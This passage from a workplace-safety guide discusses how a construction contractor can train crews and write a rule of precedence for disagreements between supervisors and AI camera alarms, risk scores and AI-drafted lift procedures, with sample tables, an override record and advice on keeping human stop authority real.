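A supervisor can pass the drill and still be worse at spotting people six months later. Occupational Health & Safety's *The Hidden Safety Risk of AI* argues that when a camera system is right 95% of the time, supervisors stop looking for what it detects and gradually lose the skill. This trade opinion piece has no data, but the mechanism is plausible, and *Verification Learning Theory* refers to documented downsides of relying on AI in writing, programming, mathematics and clinical decisions.

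Such a loss would matter even with a good camera system. If the supervisor's unaided detection rate in the worked example fell from 80% to 60%, the hazards that both the AI and the supervisor miss would double from 2 to 4, assuming independent errors, and the alarm log would not show the increase.

The article recommends rehearsing with the AI unavailable. On the crane site, the contractor could silence the alarm and repeat the staged tests of the supervisor's unaided judgement. This would show whether that judgement is getting worse and prepare the crew to work when the system breaks down.

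HSE plans to investigate a similar question through a project called ThinkSHARP, which will examine how cognitive offloading, or leaving mental work to a machine, affects human performance in major hazard and critical infrastructure industries. HSE lists it as work for 2026/27 and gives no findings, so employers can't yet use it to plan their training. The results may also apply better to a chemical plant than to a building site.

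These experiments also don't show how often to repeat training. Bahner and colleagues tested their students straight after training, and Clerc and colleagues waited only two days. A contractor could start with a short drill every three months, then shorten the interval if scores fall and lengthen it if they hold steady. The contractor should add a session after a software update, a new threshold or a change of camera position, and for anyone returning from a long absence. Because one missed alarm seemed to teach the students so much, a refresher might need only a few staged lifts, as long as they include both missed and false alarms.

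### Who else needs training

Experienced supervisors should get this training too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

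Crane operators need the full drill because they hear the alarm first and may have to stop without waiting for the supervisor. Riggers, signallers and spotters need to practise calling a stop and reporting what the camera can't detect. So does anyone who takes charge when the supervisor is away, including at night. Operators from a hire company should train with the contractor's crew, since the drill may show that the two companies have given different instructions.

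Some people who don't work on lifts also need training. Safety officers who approve a threshold should practise comparing what the system misses at each setting. People who review AI-drafted plans could practise on documents that contain both planted mistakes and correct but unfamiliar requirements, so that they can't pass by approving or rejecting everything. Project managers need to learn why a supervisor may be right to hold a lift for an alarm that turns out to be false, and to ask about the check before asking about the delay.

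The European Union's AI Act, as amended in 2026, includes a duty to support staff's AI literacy, which may cover even the chatbot that drafts lifting plans. An employer might try to meet this duty by circulating a page on how language models work, but the high school students read much the same thing and kept accepting wrong answers. A contractor that wants safer lifts should therefore record drill scores as well as attendance.

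## What a written order of precedence should contain

A trainer can mark a drill fairly only if the site has already settled which decisions are right. A rule that humans have the final say isn't enough to settle this. If the alarm sounds and the supervisor wants to carry on while the operator wants to wait, the rule doesn't determine who prevails, because both are human. If an AI-written procedure contradicts the lift plan, a manager may have signed both, so the rule doesn't determine which to follow. And if the camera misses somebody under the load, there is no alarm for anyone to overrule.

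The employer can avoid these problems by writing the rule with a separate entry for each kind of disagreement likely to arise on the site.

### The ten fields of an entry

Each entry starts by naming the decision and the type of AI output involved. "Camera alarms" is too broad a heading, because pausing a lift, resuming it and making the alarm less sensitive are different decisions, and the same person shouldn't necessarily make all three. The type of output matters because it affects how much time people have to respond.

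The next two fields cover who may stop the work, and who may release it and after what check. The stop often comes before anyone knows who is right. The check should be something a person can observe. For example, "release when someone who can see the whole zone reports it empty" is better than "release when satisfied that it is safe," which allows a release after a glance from across the site.

The entry should also specify what happens to the load during the disagreement, how long the disagreement may last, and whom to call next. According to Johnsen and Park, people in a critical situation can take ten minutes to observe what is happening, understand it and act correctly. A load shouldn't hang over a walkway for that long, so the time limit should apply to making the load safe. People can then take as long as they need to decide whether to release it. If time runs out, the crew moves the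 load to a safer state and never releases it just because nobody has objected.

Somebody also has to be able to act when the supervisor is away. The employer should name that person on the day's lift sheet, because if the rule is "the most senior person present", two people may each assume that the other is senior. In CRIOP, their method for assessing control rooms, Johnsen and colleagues recommend checking that responsibilities don't overlap and that the people who hold them know and accept them. The named person therefore needs advance notice, since a rigger who learns at noon that he is in charge until one o'clock has had little chance to accept the responsibility.

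An entry that assumes the camera is working can be dangerous when the lens is dirty or the light is fading, so another field covers what the crew does when the system is faulty or outside its tested use. The last two fields cover what the crew records and who may change a threshold.

### Four entries for the crane site

These entries and the override record below are illustrations for the hypothetical site. The time limits are guesses a real contractor would have to test, and the law may require more. On an American site, for example, the first entry would also have to require that a qualified person release any lift the operator refuses. The "lift planner" is whoever the contractor has appointed as competent to plan lifts.

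The first two entries cover disagreements during a lift.

| Field | The supervisor thinks an alarm is false | Someone sees a danger that the camera system hasn't reported |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to continue the lift | Whether to stop the lift, and when to resume |
| Type of output | Advisory alarm | Silence |
| Who may stop | The operator pauses at every alarm; anyone else may also call a stop | Anyone, by signal, shout or radio, without explaining first |
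| Who may release, and after what check | The supervisor, once someone who can see the whole danger zone, including behind the formwork, reports it empty | The supervisor, once the danger has gone and the person who called the stop agrees; otherwise the lift planner, after an inspection |
| In the meantime | The operator brings the load to the agreed safe state; nobody lowers it towards the walkway | The operator does the same, and everyone keeps clear of the load |
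| Time limit and next person | Two minutes, then set the load down on clear ground and call the safety officer | Two minutes, then set the load down if moving it is safe, and call the lift planner |
| Supervisor absent | The deputy named on the lift sheet decides; with no deputy, the load stays down | The same for a release; nobody needs the supervisor's permission to stop |
| System faulty or outside tested use | Three false alarms in an hour count as a fault; keep pausing at alarms, and post a spotter or close the walkway | If the camera should have detected the danger, post a spotter or close the walkway until someone has tested it |
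| Record | Override record, after the release | What the person saw, and whether the camera should have detected it |
| Who may change thresholds | The safety officer, in writing, between lifts | The same |

The other two cover disagreements before a lift starts.

| Field | The AI gives an unusual lift a low risk score | An AI-written procedure contradicts the lift plan |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the usual precautions are enough | Which instructions the crew follows |
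| Type of output | Advisory risk score | Document |
| Who may stop | Anyone in the crew | Anyone who notices the contradiction |
| Who may release, and after what check | The lift planner, after comparing the load, distance, weather and crew with the past lifts behind the score | The lift planner, after checking both documents against the manufacturer's instructions and the site, and signing one version |
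| In the meantime | The load stays on the ground | The lift waits, unless the crew can follow both documents at once |
| Time limit and next person | End of the shift, then postpone the lift and call the planner's substitute | One hour, then start other work and call the planner's substitute |
| Supervisor absent | The deputy may postpone the lift but not start it | The deputy may add precautions but not choose between the documents |
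| System faulty or outside tested use | If the system has no data on comparable lifts, ignore the score | If the procedure was for another crane or cites a withdrawn standard, take it out of use |
| Record | The score, what was unusual and any added precautions | The contradiction, the version chosen and the reason |
| Who may change thresholds | The safety officer; nobody rewords the job description to get a lower score | No threshold; only the lift planner may change the plan |

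The release rules for the first two entries differ because someone can usually check a camera alarm by looking at the ground, while a person who calls a stop may know something that nobody else can observe, such as how a sling felt in the hand.

In the last two entries, an AI output can delay a lift or add a precaution, but it can't justify doing less than the crew would have done without it. Morgan Lewis gives the example of a model that lowers a task's risk rating because people have always completed it without incident, even though the weather or the crew has changed. An unusual load may also get a low risk score because the system has no record of a similar load going wrong.

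When the lift plan and the AI-written procedure conflict, the lift planner has to look at both, because the procedure might correctly include a barrier that the planner forgot. Letting the lift plan prevail every time would be simpler, but it could leave that barrier out.

### An override record

Nobody should have to write anything before stopping. The crew completes the record once the load is moving again or safely on the ground, and the camera system can fill in the first line automatically.

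| Line | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Time, lift and output | 10:42, lift 17, alarm for a person under the load |
| Decision and who made it | Released at 10:44 by the deputy supervisor |
| What the check found | Rigger walked behind the formwork; nobody there; jacket on the railing |
| Follow-up | Jacket removed |
| Later review | Safety officer watched footage from the second camera; zone empty |

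At the rates in the worked example, the crew would fill in two or three of these records a day. "False alarm" isn't an acceptable answer on the third line, because it is a conclusion and gives the reviewer nothing to compare with the footage. Without the last line, the records would be little more than a list of dismissed warnings, which could look bad in court and wouldn't help the contractor improve the rule.

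### What published advice covers

The British Safety Council's *From tinkering to trust* contains ten questions for employers to answer when they write rules for AI. Greta Salvesen, who wrote it, works for Notify Technology, an outside company, so the questions aren't the Council's own guidance. The table compares them with advice from three sources introduced earlier.

| Source | Covers | Leaves the employer to decide | Rests on |
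|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Lewis | Human authority to stop work; escalation; reasons for overrides | Who restarts the work | American law and the firm's view of likely lawsuits |
| British Safety Council | Who can pause, stop or override; what the AI may do without approval; records | Who restarts the work, and after what check | One author's professional opinion |
| Gaube and colleagues | Who monitors an AI system, and how they decide and intervene | Which person prevails when two have authority | A research seminar and four examples that the researchers filled in |
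| Johnsen and colleagues | Conflicting information, shutdown authority, handovers and absent staff | The answers to the checklist questions | Use in offshore control rooms since 1990; the AI guidance is preliminary and draws mainly on aviation |

Morgan Lewis recommends setting thresholds for when a supervisor must review an AI output, when work must stop and when executives must hear about it. The firm notes that some camera systems raise hundreds of alerts in one shift, too many to escalate one by one. On the crane site, five alarms at the same spot in a week could go to the safety officer even if all five were false, because the camera may need moving.

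Gaube and colleagues offer a template for describing human oversight at three levels. On the crane site, the supervisor would deal with the current alarm, the safety officer would look for patterns across many lifts, and an auditor would check that the company was following the law. In their air traffic control example, a controller who doubts an AI recommendation has six options:

- accept it;
- override it;
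- modify it;
- ask somebody else to verify it;
- switch off the function for some situations, if the risk is severe;
- refer the problem to technical support.

The fourth option is probably the most useful for a crane supervisor, who might otherwise see only "accept" and "dismiss" on the display. The third and fifth would need more care, because an order of precedence shouldn't let a supervisor switch off the alarm during a lift.

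The air traffic example gives both controllers and their supervisors authority to override the AI, but doesn't specify which of them prevails. It lists unclear responsibility between them as a risk. In Gaube and colleagues' hiring example, filling in the template showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Filling it in can therefore reveal gaps, but they report no field trial of whether it makes work safer.

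CRIOP comes closest to the disagreements on the crane site. Its scenario questions include whether other information can contradict the main source, and whether a rule establishes which source to trust. An appendix by Barry Kirwan adds questions about AI, such as whether operators who can't override the system can appeal to somebody more senior, and whether the AI may act when nobody has decided in time. The last question matters little for a camera that only sounds an alarm, but the contractor would have to answer it before connecting the camera to the hoist.

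### Testing the document

The contractor can find many mistakes in the entries before anyone uses them. In CRIOP, a group diagrams a scenario, with a line for each person or system and the events in the order they happen. At each action, the group considers what the person knows, what they might misunderstand, and how a different action could cause harm. A full CRIOP analysis usually takes two to five meeting days, plus preparation and a report. The crane crew could probably walk through its four entries in an afternoon.

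Suppose the supervisor is at lunch and the deputy has just waved the load on when the alarm sounds. The first entry requires somebody to look behind the formwork, but the only rigger on the ground is steadying the load with a rope. Nobody can make the check within two minutes, so the contractor needs either another person at lunchtime or a ban on lifts over the walkway until the supervisor returns. The contractor can also use this scenario to test whether an instruction prevails merely because it came first, as seems to have happened at Überlingen.

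The people who draft the order should include the crane hire company's operator, the night supervisor and a subcontractor's rigger, because each may have different instructions. Johnsen and colleagues describe a similar effort on offshore supply ships, where collisions and injuries had increased and one person had died in 2000. Crews, managers and regulators set up a joint group called the Captains' Forum, and safety improved significantly. Other changes may have contributed, but the example at least comes from ordinary work rather than a laboratory.

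Once the document is in use, the safety officer can compare overrides with what the footage later shows, but one month is rarely enough. In 20 working days, the supervisor in the worked example would cancel about 54 of the AI's stops, about one of them wrongly. Roughly a third of months would contain no wrong cancellation by chance, even if the supervisor's checks hadn't improved. Over three months, the chance of finding none falls to about 4%, assuming the reviewer detects every missed hazard. If the supervisor mostly just glanced before the wrong cancellations but walked round the formwork before the right ones, the contractor should tighten the check or find out why people skip it.

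An incident or near miss should also prompt a review. The Institute for Work & Health's *How to make AI healthier and safer for workers* (2026) recommends checking incident reports for signs that an AI system failed, gave a wrong or harmful output, or operated beyond its limits. The contractor should also check whether people followed the order of precedence. The entry may be wrong if they followed it and somebody was still under the load, or it may have been unworkable if they didn't follow it.

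A software update also puts the system outside its tested use until someone repeats the comparison on recorded footage. Gaube and colleagues note that changes to air traffic systems often have to run in simulation for several weeks without incident before controllers use them. A building site can't match that, but it can keep a spotter under the hook for a few days after an update.

### Situations that nobody foresaw

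One objection is that no written rule can anticipate everything that happens on a site. Johnsen and colleagues distinguish "work as imagined" from "work as done", and warn that a large gap between the two can lead to accidents. Adding entries won't necessarily close the gap. A 30-page document would be hard to use during a lift and could easily contradict itself, as the Tupolev's operations manual did.

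A short document with a default for everything it leaves out is better. By default, anyone may stop the work, the operator brings the load to a safe state, and the supervisor calls the lift planner before releasing it. Each entry could also include a one-line reason. According to CRIOP's guidance, operators are less likely to do something else if they know why the employer expects a certain action. A reason also helps people apply the rule to cases its author didn't consider.

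People must also be able to depart from an entry when following it would be dangerous. For example, if the operator is holding the load still after an alarm and a gust starts to swing it, the supervisor should have it set down immediately on clear ground, whatever the entry requires. The supervisor may depart from the entry to make the load safer but not to keep the job moving, and should report it afterwards. If crews keep departing from the same entry, the contractor probably needs to change it.

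This only partly answers the objection. People will sometimes disagree about which state is safer, and the supervisor will then have to choose with little help from the document.

### Authority on paper and in practice

A more serious objection is that written authority means little if supervisors suffer for using it. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) applies a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. A supervisor may have the right to hold a lift, but a project manager who complains about every delay has much of the real authority.

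Having real authority may also affect how carefully people check. Espinal Maya describes an economic model in which a firm may leave a decision with a person even when an AI system would decide better, because people put less effort into their judgement once the decision is no longer theirs. A supervisor whose decisions never stand likewise has little reason to look behind the formwork. This is theory, however, and only 14 of the 120 papers in Espinal Maya's review of human-centred workplaces dealt with who has authority to decide.

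Ko (2026) argues in *The Third Performer* that the organisation decides whether an override is "real or symbolic". Her article is an opinion piece that promotes her own framework, but it raises a practical question about who does the extra work when AI is wrong. Starbucks withdrew an AI stock-counting tool across North America in 2026 after persistent errors, which workers had to find and correct on top of their normal jobs.

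On the crane site, the contractor can schedule time for the extra work of checking alarms. With the error rates in the worked example, the crew would pause nearly five lifts a day, for a total of about a quarter of an hour if each check took three minutes. A supervisor who has that time in the day's plan doesn't have to choose between checking the walkway and finishing on schedule. The contractor should also agree not to charge a subcontractor for a stop that one of its workers called in good faith.

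The written order should also cover targets and bonuses. Gaube and colleagues warn against productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. CRIOP's checklist includes whether operators can shut down without consulting a supervisor, and under its guidance employers must not reward operators for maintaining production when they should have stopped.

The contractor also needs a rule for honest mistakes. Johnsen and Park recommend just culture, an aviation principle defined in EU law, under which employers don't punish front-line staff for decisions in keeping with their training and experience, but don't tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. A supervisor who made the required check and still missed somebody would then have little to fear from the employer, while one who knowingly skipped the check might face discipline. A court could still take a different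 view.

Finally, the contractor can look for signs that people aren't using their authority to stop lifts. In the worked example, the supervisor would see danger on about 24 lifts a month that the AI doesn't flag, and nearly all of those lifts would be safe. If a month passes without anyone calling a stop, conditions may have improved, or people may have learned that calling one gets them into trouble. The safety officer should ask the crew privately what happened to the last person who stopped a lift.
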